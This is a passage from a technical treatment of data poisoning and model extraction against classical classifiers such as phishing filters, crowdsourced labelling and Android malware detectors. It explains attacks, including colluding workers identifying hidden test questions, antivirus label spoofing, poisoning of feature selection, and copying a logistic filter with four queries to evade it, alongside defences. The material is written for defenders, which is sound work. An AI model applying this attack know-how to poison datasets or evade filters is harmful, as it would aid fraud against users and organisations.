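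The ranking of methods changed when the attackers lied only about chosen items (20% of the product pairs or 10% of the tweets) and answered the rest truthfully. Dawid–Skene became one of the worst methods on the chosen items, because the attackers' truthful answers had given them high reliability estimates. Overall accuracy rose as more attackers joined, since most of their answers were correct, so an owner who monitored only overall accuracy would have missed the attack. A neural network and a version of majority voting that penalises suspicious workers did best on the chosen items. Attackers who knew the method and everyone else's answers did far more damage to overall accuracy, driving it to zero for every method with a much smaller share of the crowd.

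Tahmasebian and colleagues found that collecting more answers per item consistently made attacks harder, which supports using repeated votes. Their results also mean that an owner should choose an aggregation method to suit the attack in the threat model. Dawid–Skene is a good choice against careless workers and indiscriminate liars, but a poor one against patient attackers with a specific target.

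*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested another correction, which gives less weight to answers from people who were more likely to respond. The experiment added fake workers until they supplied half of all labels. When the fake workers answered at random, the weighted vote stayed accurate while majority voting got worse. The weighted vote's advantage was larger when the fake workers colluded. But every fake worker answered every task, which made them unusually easy to discount. An attacker could spread the same answers over many less active accounts.

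### Hidden test questions

A *hidden test question*, or gold question, is an item whose answer the owner already knows, mixed in with ordinary work. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) cites a recommendation that 10–20% of items be test questions. It used questions with both "yes" and "no" answers so that nobody could pass by always giving the same answer. For the preference labels that train chatbots, where the better answer is often a matter of taste, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes selecting comparisons with highly certain answers as test questions.

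Test questions catch careless annotators more reliably than moderate attackers. Someone who flips 10% of labels at random, and makes no other mistakes, answers 20 test questions correctly with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. That seems low, but an honest annotator who errs 5% of the time has only a 36% chance of a perfect score. Letting more people pass helps both of them:

| Mistakes allowed in 20 questions | Attacker who flips 10% passes | Honest annotator who errs 5% of the time passes |
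|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 36% |
| 1 | 39% | 74% |
| 6 (a 70% pass mark) | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker who mislabels only one class will always pass a test that omits that class, no matter how many other questions it includes. The phishing provider would need test messages that imitate the bank. More generally, an owner should take test questions from every group of items that the threat model lists as a target.

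According to *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020), a good set of test questions has unambiguous answers spread evenly over the possible labels. The questions should resemble ordinary items, and none should appear too often. Experts usually have to write the answers, so owners keep the set small and reuse it. Colluding workers can then work out which questions are tests.

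Checco and colleagues simulated workers pooling what they had seen to identify test questions, using records from a real job in which 230 workers gave 76,183 answers and 4.3% of the questions were tests. If everyone colluded, then after an initial period workers needed to answer only about half the questions to stay above the 70% pass mark. If only 10% colluded, they would save almost no time.

In live trials with 244 workers, the researchers told some of them which questions were tests. Average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, perhaps because the workers felt less stress. However, these workers wanted to be paid and had no reason to corrupt the data. A poisoner could use the same knowledge to answer the test questions correctly and give false labels for the rest.

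One remedy is to use more test questions, but Checco and colleagues estimated that raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of one job. Showing the least-used questions first made no significant difference. Keeping the same workers for longer should help, because fewer people then see each test question. Freshly generated questions would be ideal if the owner can afford to design them.

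### Building and guarding a trusted set

The answers to test questions usually come from a *trusted set*, a small collection of examples whose labels someone has checked independently of the normal labelling process. An owner can also use this set to measure how well a label audit works, and some training methods use it to correct for wrong labels. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists access to a separate clean data set among the main assumptions behind defences against poisoning, so an owner without one has fewer options.

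The first step in a label audit is choosing which items to check. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but can easily miss a small attack. Suppose an attacker has flipped 50 of 50,000 labels. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 36% chance of containing none of them. If all 50 are among 500 messages that mention one company, checking 100 of those messages at random is almost certain to find some. A sensible audit combines a random sample with extra items from the groups that an attacker would most like to affect.

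At least two people should then relabel each item without seeing its existing label or each other's answers, and an expert should settle disagreements. These reviewers need better evidence than the original labellers had. If the labels normally come from antivirus engines, rerunning the same engines would only repeat a spoofed label, so an analyst has to examine the app.

The owner should store the finished set on a separate system that neither the annotators nor the people who maintain the training labels can access, and record everyone who reads it. The owner can also divide the set, using one part for test questions, which will gradually leak as annotators see them, and keeping the other on the protected system for final checks only.

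An attacker who learns the contents of the trusted set can pass tests drawn from it, avoid flipping labels on similar examples, and rehearse an attack until it leaves accuracy on the set unchanged. The owner should replace the leaked examples, because a good score on them is no longer evidence that the rest of the data is clean. Their labels are still correct, so the owner can still train on them. An attacker who can edit the set does more harm, because every check that relies on it will then favour the wrong answers. In that case, the owner should recheck the whole set.

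### Signed and versioned labels

Once a label has passed these checks, the owner needs to know if anyone changes it. A *cryptographic hash* is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one label in the file produces a different code. A *digital signature* ties that code to a secret key held by one person or program. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that it has not changed since.

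In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and international partners issued guidance on securing AI data (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). The guidance, *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), recommends signing the original data and having whoever makes a later change sign the new version. It also recommends keeping the history of changes in a signed, append-only record, so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed. Before each training run, a program should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team should stop training and audit the database. The agencies want user feedback held to the same standards as other training data.

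Each entry in a record of labels could hold the item's hash, the label, the annotator, the approver, the date and the version of the labelling instructions. If the team later catches a dishonest annotator, it can use the record to find every label that person supplied and every model trained on them, then remove those labels and retrain. Without the record, the team might have to recheck every label.

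The item's hash matters because an attacker can make a label wrong by changing the item it describes. Many public image sets are lists of web addresses and captions, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture behind it. The NSA reports that buying enough addresses for an effective attack can cost as little as $60. A program can detect and discard replaced pictures by comparing each download's hash with the one recorded when the list was made.

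A valid signature shows that a label has not changed since it was signed, but not that the label is true. A dishonest annotator, or a thief with the annotator's key, can sign a false label. In the phishing example, the provider could sign all 1,600 false labels on arrival, and every signature would be valid.

Newer guidance makes a similar point about outside data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised its advice on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published the joint text in March as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). It refers readers to the 2025 guidance on general data security and warns that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before the source published the data. It therefore also recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system and testing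 it for poisoning before moving it into the organisation's own systems.

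## Using fixed expert rules for labels and features

Signatures and access controls cannot show that a label was true when it arrived. For some decisions, a pipeline's owner can ignore incoming labels and use a *fixed expert rule* instead. This is a rule for labels, features or decisions that people write and the pipeline never re-estimates from incoming data.

Poisoned data cannot change a fixed rule, but anyone who knows the rule can try to craft an example that gets the label they want. If the bank in the phishing example publishes a list of its web domains, the email provider could label as phishing any message that claims to come from the bank but links to a domain outside the list. If the criminal group's 1,600 messages link to its own fake site, they would all be labelled correctly, and another 10,000 false reports would not change the labels because the rule does not use reports.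 But the group can read the list too. It might get its page onto a listed domain, or word its messages so that the provider's program does not detect that they claim to come from the bank.

### Where a fixed rule can act

People can fix the labels, the final decisions, the list of features or the shape of the model. Each choice leaves something for an attacker to influence:

| Kind of rule | Example | What poisoned data can still change | How an attacker might get round it |
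|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling rule | Label mail as phishing if it claims to come from the bank but links elsewhere | Labels on mail the rule does not cover | Craft a message that gets the wrong label |
| Veto | Block such mail even if the trained filter would deliver it | Decisions the veto does not cover | Avoid the conditions that trigger the veto |
| Fixed feature list | Always measure the age of a link's domain | The weight the model gives each feature | Use a trick that no listed feature measures |
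| Model constraint | Never let an extra suspicious link lower the score | How much each link raises the score | Remove suspicious links |

A veto acts after training, so it still works if the model is already poisoned. A veto that can only block mail cannot help a phisher get a message delivered, but someone who wants a competitor's mail blocked might try to trigger it. The owner should therefore decide whether the veto blocks or allows mail based on the attacker in the threat model.

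### Combining many labelling rules

One rule rarely covers a whole data set. *Data Programming* (2016) proposed that users write many small programs, called *labelling functions*, that each label part of the data. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a complete system. A labelling function reads an item and either returns a label or abstains. One might return "phishing" if a link's domain is less than a week old, and another might return "legitimate" if the recipient has written to the sender before.

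Snorkel runs every function on every unlabelled item, combines their votes into a probability for each label, and trains an ordinary model on those probabilities. In the simplest two-label version, the vote $\Lambda_{ij}$ of function $j$ on item $i$ is $+1$, $-1$ or, for an abstention, 0. The votes combine as a weighted sum:

$$f_w(\Lambda_i)=\sum_j w_j\Lambda_{ij},\qquad w_j=\ln\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}$$

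Here $\alpha_j$ is the function's accuracy when it votes. If the functions err independently and both labels are equally common, the probability of the label $+1$ is $1/(1+e^{-f_w})$. Snorkel has no true labels to compare the votes with, so it estimates the accuracies from how often the functions agree with each other, much as the Dawid–Skene method does for annotators.

Ratner and colleagues found that models trained this way performed, on average, within 3.60% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. The final model can also classify examples that the rules don't cover. In one medical task, the trained neural network correctly classified a sentence on which all 33 labelling functions had abstained. More recently, *SALUS* (2026) uses labelling functions to find wrong annotations in tests of software that turns questions into database queries.

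Weighting can make a compromised function more harmful. Suppose Snorkel estimates that one function is 90% accurate and two others are 70% accurate, which gives them weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. A phisher crafts a message that the 90% function labels "legitimate" and the other two label "phishing". The weighted sum is −2.20 + 0.85 + 0.85 = −0.50, which gives the message only a 38% probability of being phishing, whereas a simple majority vote would have labelled it correctly.

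An outsider who fools a function changes only the labels of the items they craft, but someone who can edit the function, or a database it reads, can affect every item it votes on. If the function becomes wrong everywhere, its votes will conflict with the others' and it will lose weight. But if it is wrong only about mail that imitates one bank, it will keep nearly all its weight, like the crowd workers who lied about a few chosen items.

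Functions that duplicate one another cause a larger problem. Ratner and colleagues describe ten functions, five of which always give the same label and are right half the time. The other five make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent will estimate that the identical five are 100% accurate and the other five are 50% accurate. An attacker might make several functions agree in this way by corrupting a single database they all read.

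Snorkel can estimate which labelling functions are correlated and adjust for the correlations. A simpler method, in *Curating Naturally Adversarial Datasets for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), keeps only functions whose correlations fall below a threshold, preferring those that label the most items. *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (2021) reports a test with ten copies of a deliberately bad function. Earlier ways of combining votes quickly got worse, but a system that trained the vote weights and the final model together kept its initial performance.

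Other methods are designed for the worst case. *Adversarial Label Learning* (2018) allows for labelling functions whose errors combine to mislead the model, but needs reasonably good estimates of their error rates. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) studies a related approach that minimises the largest possible error, and warns that this approach can be too pessimistic.

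An owner can measure the labelling functions' error rates on a trusted set, then freeze the resulting weights so that new items can't change them. In Snorkel, by contrast, people write the functions but the weights come from incoming data, so an attacker who submits enough items could shift them. If a function is right 90% of the time, measuring its accuracy to within about three percentage points takes roughly 400 checked items on which it votes, so rules that rarely apply need a specially chosen sample.

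### Antivirus signatures that mislabelled harmless apps

Antivirus signatures are fixed rules too. Analysts write many of them to recognise pieces of known malware, such as a particular string of bytes. People who build training sets often count an app as malicious if enough antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag it. Lan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this practice to get harmless Android apps mislabelled.

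The researchers managed to unpack and rebuild 20,284 of 20,769 harmless apps. They then made versions that each contained a small, inactive piece of known malware, and uploaded a random sample of 160 to VirusTotal. The service flagged all 160, and on average 13 of its 62 engines flagged each app. As a control, the researchers submitted all 20,284 rebuilt apps without the added piece, and no engine flagged any of them. The added piece must therefore have caused the false verdicts, even though the signatures worked as intended.

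The researchers kept the number of uploads small to avoid polluting public data, and VirusTotal deleted the 160 apps at their request. Offline, they installed 19,067 altered apps on simulated phones with nine antivirus products. At least one product flagged every app.

Three widely used programs for extracting features from Android apps ignored the added piece. The training data for a detector that used their output would therefore pair the ordinary features of a harmless app with the label "malicious", as if someone had flipped the label. Lan and colleagues simulated the effect on about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, using 80% for training. They relabelled randomly chosen harmless training apps as malicious and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. The table gives the percentage of malware each detector caught when it raised false alarms on 1% of harmless apps.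 Boosted trees and random forests both combine many small decision trees.

| Features and model | No poisoning | 1% of training set poisoned | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, SVM | 92.4 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 74.6 | 57.3 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 96.5 | 96.0 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 91.3 |
| Drebin, neural network | 90.3 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 56.6 | 46.7 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 85.8 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 83.5 | 80.5 |
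| MalScan, random forest | 88.4 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 81.6 |

With 1% poisoning, no detector lost more than about two percentage points. The losses were larger when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless apps. The neural network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3% with 1% poisoning and to 14.7% with 5%. The boosted trees' rate fell from 85.2% to 83.9% with 1% poisoning and to 78.1% with 5%. The network's drop at 5% is clear, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop at 1% is uncertain.

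A targeted attack needed far fewer false labels. The researchers targeted TikTok by adding simulated variants of it, all labelled malicious, to the training set. Five variants, or 0.015% of the training data, made four of the five detectors flag the real app in every run at a 1% false alarm rate. The fifth detector, a neural network, flagged it in 80% of runs. The attack hardly changed overall detection.

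A stricter threshold helped some detectors. With the false-alarm rate set at 0.1%, five variants never succeeded against the SVM or the boosted trees, but they still worked in 60% to 90% of runs against the other three detectors. The SVM also withstood 1,000 variants, while 500 defeated the boosted trees every time. The variants existed only as lists of features, and the results come from a single target app, so the success rates may differ for other apps.

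Lan and colleagues also tested a defence called *Deep k-NN*, which looks for labels that disagree with those of the most similar training examples. They used 100 TikTok variants and compared each example with its 3 or 11 nearest neighbours. The results for 11 neighbours were:

| Features and model | Attack success at 1% false alarms, without → with defence | Attack success at 0.1% false alarms | Malware caught at 0.1% false alarms |
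|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, SVM | 100% → 90% | 0% → 0% | 61.7% → 64.1% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100% → 100% | 80% → 0% | 86.8% → 69.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 70% → 100% | 30% → 80% | 54.1% → 57.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 55.5% → 9.2% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 62.6% → 12.7% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the defence was almost useless. At 0.1%, it stopped the attack on three detectors, but two of them then caught very little malware. Even without an attack, the defence reduced the MalScan detector's detection rate from 66.8% to 14.3%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the defence failed because the variants were so similar that each one's nearest neighbours were mostly other variants with the same false label. The defence might work better against an attack with only five variants, since at most four of a variant's 11 neighbours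 could be other variants, but the study did not test this.

Lan and colleagues suggest that detectors could measure parts of an app that current feature extractors ignore, and that detector owners could search for apps with nearly identical features but conflicting labels. Antivirus companies could also keep allow-lists of the original digital signatures for some legitimate apps, because altering an app breaks its developer's signature. A detector's owner could use such a list to overrule a poisoned model that flagged the genuine TikTok. The researchers regard defences applied during training as incomplete because people can still submit altered files for labelling. They consider a tamper-proof labelling process the main unsolved problem.

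### Choosing features by hand or from data

The Android detectors missed the added piece because their features did not include it. An owner could instead use a training procedure to select features from a much larger set, but poisoned data could then influence the selection.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, measured this effect on a detector of malicious PDF files. The features were counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure. The researchers trained on 300 files and tested on 5,000, and averaged the results over five random samples. They compared three methods that fit a weight $w_k$ to each keyword by minimising

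$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac12\big(w^\top x_i+b-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The first term is the error on the training labels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty $\Omega$ on large weights. *LASSO* uses the penalty $\sum_k|w_k|$, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so discards their keywords. *Ridge regression* uses $\tfrac12\sum_k w_k^2$, which spreads the weight over more keywords. The *elastic net* mixes the two penalties.

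The attacker added up to 75 crafted examples, which made up 20% of the enlarged training set. LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%, and the errors of the other two methods rose slightly less. Adding copies of random training files with flipped labels did far less damage. An attacker with only a similar data set did about as much harm as one with the real training data.

To measure the effect on feature selection, Xiao and colleagues compared the top $k$ keywords before and after poisoning. If the two lists share $r$ of $d$ possible keywords, their *consistency index* is

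$$I=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

Two identical lists of the top 30 of 114 keywords score 1. Lists that share eight keywords score about 0, because two random lists would share about that many. With less than 5% poisoning, or about 15 crafted files, LASSO's choices became almost random by this measure, while ridge regression's were more stable.

A feature list written by experts would keep an index of 1 because poisoned data could not change it, but it would not necessarily keep the error low. Ridge regression discarded fewer keywords than LASSO, yet its error rose almost as much, which suggests that much of the increase came from changes to the weights. An owner who fixes the features still has to protect the labels that determine those weights.

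Fixed lists also miss new features, though many of these are rare. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) studied 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024 and found that 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Because many of the new strings were rare, that figure overstates the problem. A list of 10,000 strings chosen in 2021 covered a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year and 27% in the test period.

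They then replaced the list with a text encoder that could read any string. The detector's *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall, rose from 42.9% to 48.1%. For a version with the constraint described below, it rose from 35.0% to 38.4%, but a longer fixed list of 100,000 strings did just as well.

### Constraining what a model can learn

An expert may know whether a feature should raise or lower a file's score without knowing how much weight it deserves. A *monotone classifier* builds in that knowledge. If every feature of file $x'$ is at least as high as the same feature of file $x$, then $f(x)\le f(x')$, where $f$ is the classifier's score. When higher values mean more suspicion, raising a feature's value can never make a file look safer. Microsoft explains that malware authors often add clean features to their files to confuse detectors, but they would have to remove malicious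 features to fool a monotone model.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to 1.1 million Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They sorted features by how an attacker could change them. Malware can easily import an extra library but may need the ones it already uses, so imports can safely count as suspicious. A trusted company's digital signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so its absence can count as suspicious. They dropped features that attackers could change freely in both directions, such as network addresses, which left about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

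Over five test periods, the monotone classifier caught an average of 61.9% of malware with an average false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The paper describes this gap of almost 13 percentage points as the detection given up for security, but the gap reflects both the dropped features and the constraint.

Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either the monotone classifier or the ordinary one flagged it. One combination caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone classifier alone caught 56%, and an attacker could not hide those programs with the easy changes the researchers had listed. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, and an attacker could evade it.

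The loss in performance varies between data sets. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone classifiers averaged 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDF files, with a false positive rate below 2%. An ordinary neural network reached 99.9% accuracy with a 0.07% false positive rate, so the monotonicity constraint may have reduced accuracy only slightly but caused many more false positives.

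Herzog and colleagues isolated the effect of the monotone constraint by giving the ordinary and monotone versions of each model the same features. The constraint reduced F1 by 23% for a linear model, 37% for boosted trees and 65% for a neural network. Adding harmless code never hid malware that a monotone detector would otherwise have caught, but these detectors still missed a lot of undisguised malware. An attacker who knew the model succeeded against ordinary detectors from earlier research at least 95.7% of the time, with one exception at 64.4%.

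Their own detector, MalSets, scores an app's set of feature strings $S$ as

$$f(S)=w^\top\max_{s\in S}\phi(e(s))+b,\qquad w\ge 0$$

The encoder $e$ and the network $\phi$ turn each string into a list of numbers, and the model keeps the largest value in each position. Adding a string cannot lower these maximums, and the weights $w$ cannot be negative, so the score cannot fall. The constraint reduced MalSets's F1 by 20%, to 38.4%, but it still beat ten of the twelve earlier detectors.

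These experiments concern attackers who disguise finished malware, and Incer and colleagues explicitly assume clean training data. Even so, the constraint limits some poisoning. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 files with a suspicious feature are malicious, compared with 300 of 1,000 files without it. If a poisoner gets 700 of the 900 labelled benign, the recorded share of malware is 20% with the feature and 30% without it. An ordinary model could then learn to treat the feature as evidence that a file is benign. A monotone model cannot learn this. Its best fit is 25% for both groups, so it ignores the feature.

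An attacker cannot train a monotone detector to ignore malware when a trigger is added, because an addition can never lower the score. False labels can still make the detector miss malware that has no trigger. They can also raise the scores of harmless programs, as in label spoofing. Herzog and colleagues warn that monotonicity does not prevent poisoning, and that adding malicious features to harmless apps could even make MalSets easier to poison.

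A stronger guarantee would need features that attackers cannot change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) rules this out for malware because attackers can at least partly modify almost every feature. It also proves that every detector robust to a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features. The expert's judgement about what attackers can change therefore matters more than the choice of algorithm. If that judgement is wrong, the guarantee does not apply to the real attacker.

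### Ageing and authors' mistakes

A model with a fixed constraint still goes out of date. Incer and colleagues trained a monotone classifier on data up to July 2013, when it caught 77% of malware. By June 2014, without retraining, it caught 45%, and its false positive rate had risen from 0.8% to 5.5%. The ordinary classifier's detection rate fell from 85% to 48%. Both kinds need regular retraining, and an attacker could poison each new batch of data.

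Written rules go out of date too. Suppose the bank starts using a new domain and 2,000 of its genuine messages enter the phishing filter's training set before anyone updates the list. The rule will label all 2,000 as phishing, which is more false labels than the criminal group caused in a week. A program repeats its author's mistake on every matching item, whereas a tired annotator's mistakes are scattered. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) notes that programmed rules can have more systematic biases and correlations than human annotators. Rules work best for checkable facts that change slowly, such as a bank's domains, and are less suitable for judgements such as whether a message sounds suspicious.

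### Choosing, guarding and revising rules

Owners sometimes automate updates to keep a rule current, but this can undo its protection. If a program adds a sender to an allow-list after 100 "not phishing" reports, an attacker with 100 accounts can get on the list. Incer and colleagues found candidates for their list of trusted software signers in the training data, then checked each one by hand. An owner can combine data and human judgement in a similar way:

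1. Start with the predictions that matter most in the threat model. For each proposed rule, ask an expert what an attacker would have to change to satisfy or avoid it, and what that would cost. Reject a rule if the change is cheap and the harm serious.
2. Decide whether the rule will assign labels, veto decisions, choose features or constrain the model. Let it abstain when its conditions are unclear, and send those items to people.
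3. Test the rule on a trusted set. Record how many items it covers and its error rate in each important group, then ask someone who knows the rule to try to defeat it.
4. Let a named expert propose changes, but require approval from a second person who neither wrote the change nor supplies labels. Give the training program permission to read the rules but not to edit them. Apply the same controls to any list or database that a rule reads.
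5. Sign each version and record which one labelled each item, so that the team can find and correct the labels if a rule turns out to be wrong.
6. Track how often the rule applies and how often it conflicts with user reports or other rules. A sudden change should prompt a review but never edit the rule automatically. Set a review date as well, because an outdated rule may produce no obvious conflicts.
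7. Confirm the reason for a revision outside the incoming data. If an email announces that the bank has a new domain, call the bank on a number already on file.
8. Run the old and new versions on the trusted set and on recent items. Have people check a sample of the items whose labels differ, without knowing which version gave which label. Then train a model with each version and compare clean accuracy and errors in the groups most at risk.
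9. Agree beforehand what results the revision must achieve, and keep the old version ready in case the new one causes problems. For an urgent threat, two people can approve a temporary rule that expires after a few days unless it passes the full test.

For the bank's new domain, the comparison in step 8 should show label changes only for the 2,000 messages that link to it. If it also shows changes for 40 messages that link to other sites, the approver should reject the revision until someone has explained those 40 changes.

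## How publicly known features help an attacker

An attacker who knows which features a model uses can use that knowledge in two ways. The first is *model extraction*, building a working copy of the model from its answers to queries. A phisher with a copy of a provider's filter can test thousands of messages on it in private and send only the ones that pass. The second is rehearsing a poisoning attack on a *substitute*, a separate model that the attacker trains. The attacker can do this without querying the real model, so limiting queries does not prevent it.

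### Copying a model with four queries

A *logistic model* adds up its weighted features and an intercept $b$, then converts the total into a probability $p$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

The *log-odds* of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is 50%. Anyone who sees the model's confidence can calculate the log-odds and recover the sum inside the model.

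Suppose a phishing filter has three public features, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the message links to a domain less than a week old, whether it asks for a password, and whether the recipient has written to the sender before. The filter blocks any message it rates above 50% and writes its confidence in the message's header. The attacker sends four messages to an account they own:

| Features | Confidence | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
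|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 11.9% | −2 | The intercept is −2 |
| 100 | 73.1% | 1 | The new-domain weight is 1 − (−2) = 3 |
| 010 | 26.9% | −1 | The password weight is −1 − (−2) = 1 |
| 001 | 7.6% | −2.5 | The earlier-contact weight is −2.5 − (−2) = −0.5 |

The copy matches the filter on all eight combinations, including the four that the attacker never sent. For example, a message with all three features has log-odds of −2 + 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, or a probability of 82%. The attacker can also see from the copy that the filter blocks every combination with a new domain and delivers the rest, so they only need to move the fake page to an older domain.

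Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) give the general rule in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. A logistic model with $d$ known features has $d+1$ unknown numbers, and each answer gives one equation, so an attacker needs exactly $d+1$ independent queries, however much data the owner used for training. A query is independent if the earlier answers do not already determine its result. After 000, 100 and 010, for instance, querying 110 would add nothing. On a range of public data sets, the researchers copied two-class logistic models perfectly with an average of 41 queries and a maximum of 113.

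They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML. Copying an Amazon model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents. Amazon sorted each number into ranges before giving it to the model, and did not disclose the boundaries. The researchers found them by varying one number at a time until the confidence jumped. They worked out other undocumented steps by guessing, extracting a copy of the model and checking whether it matched. An owner who publishes a model's raw inputs may therefore conceal very little by hiding how a program processes them.

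### What a hidden feature does to the copy

Suppose the filter also uses a secret fourth feature, poor sender reputation, with a weight of 3. If the attacker made all four queries from a sender with a good reputation, the copy is correct for that sender. When the attacker switches to a sender with a poor reputation, the real filter's log-odds rise by 3 for every message. The copy still predicts 12% for a message with none of the public features, but the real filter rates it at 73% and blocks it. The real filter blocks all eight combinations of the public features, although the copy predicts that four will get through.

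The copy is even less reliable if the hidden feature changes during the queries. If the sender's reputation becomes poor after the second message, the last two log-odds are 2 and 0.5, and the attacker calculates weights of 3, 4 and 2.5. Earlier contact with the recipient then appears to make a message more suspicious, when it actually makes the message less suspicious.

A careful attacker could repeat the first query and discover that a hidden feature affects the score. The log-odds would be 1 instead of −2, and the difference of 3 is the feature's weight. The attacker would still not know what the feature is. A secret feature is more useful to the defender if outsiders cannot change it at will.

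### When the model returns only a label

If the filter returns only verdicts, without confidence scores, the same queries reveal much less. The filter would give the same verdicts on all eight combinations if the password weight were 1.9 instead of 1, so the attacker could not distinguish the two weights with any number of queries about those three features. The attacker would still learn that the new domain decides the outcome, which is enough for a phisher.

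Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, base their analysis on the difference between copying a classifier and evading it. Their attacker starts with one flagged item and one unflagged item, and can learn only whether the classifier flags each item submitted. The attacker tries to find the smallest change that gets a flagged item through.

If the features are continuous and the classifier is linear, the attacker changes a flagged item's features one at a time to match those of an unflagged item until the classifier stops flagging it. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then adjusts that feature to find a point close to the boundary, and measures how far each of the other features has to move to cross it. A feature that has to move twice as far has half the weight. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

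Lowd and Meek proved that, with yes-or-no features, even determining whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. But the attacker does not need to know every weight. If all changes count equally, the attacker can repeatedly undo unnecessary changes and replace two changes with one, which produces a disguise with at most twice as many changes as the best one.

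One study tested a word-changing attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. The attacker knew only a list of English words. With 1,000 common words, about 0.3% of the features, the attacker got spam past a naive Bayes filter by changing a median of 34 words, using about 25,000 queries. With 23,000 dictionary words, the median fell to 23 changes, but the attack took about 261,000 queries. Partial knowledge of the features was therefore enough to evade the filter, though the attacker had to change more words when it knew fewer features.

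The attack failed to start in 16.3% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 27.6% of runs against the other. In those runs, swapping words in the message body never revealed a feature that mattered, because features outside the body had too much influence. Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could probably get round this by changing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages.

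Tramèr and colleagues later measured how much more label-only extraction costs. The table gives the average number of queries, with the copy's agreement with the original on test data in brackets:

| Model | With confidences | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Multi-class logistic | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.2%) |
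| SVM with a curved boundary | Gives no confidences | 2,050 (over 99%) |

Neural networks take more queries to copy because they have more parameters and their decision boundaries curve, so a few points on the boundary do not determine the rest. Decision trees are nonlinear too, but an attacker can use their confidence scores to identify which branch an input followed. Tramèr and colleagues used this to copy a BigML tree with 26 leaves in 1,150 queries. Rounding confidence scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attacks on logistic models. Rounding to two or three places made the copies less accurate, but still far more accurate than copies made from labels alone.

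A model that is hard to copy may still be easy to evade. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends Lowd and Meek's approach to a family of classifiers that attackers generally cannot reverse-engineer efficiently. It finds small changes to an input that let it evade detection, without building a copy of the classifier.

Extraction leaves evidence in the query log. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a later review with the same main title as Lowd and Meek's paper, criticises Tramèr and colleagues for using random queries, which look nothing like legitimate inputs. An owner could notice such queries even if they were spread over many accounts that sent only ten each. Queries made by editing a few words of a real email, as in Lowd and Meek's experiment, would probably be harder to spot.

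### Recent results and a deployed product

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) distinguishes between attackers who want a model that gives similar outputs and those who want the target's exact weights. Much of the newest work concerns exact weights. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a Eurocrypt 2025 paper showed that an attacker who sees only labels can extract a deep network in polynomial time. However, the newer paper found that a single neuron that is almost always on can stop the attack. The attacker learns about some neurons by finding inputs that switch them on or off, and for such a neuron this becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

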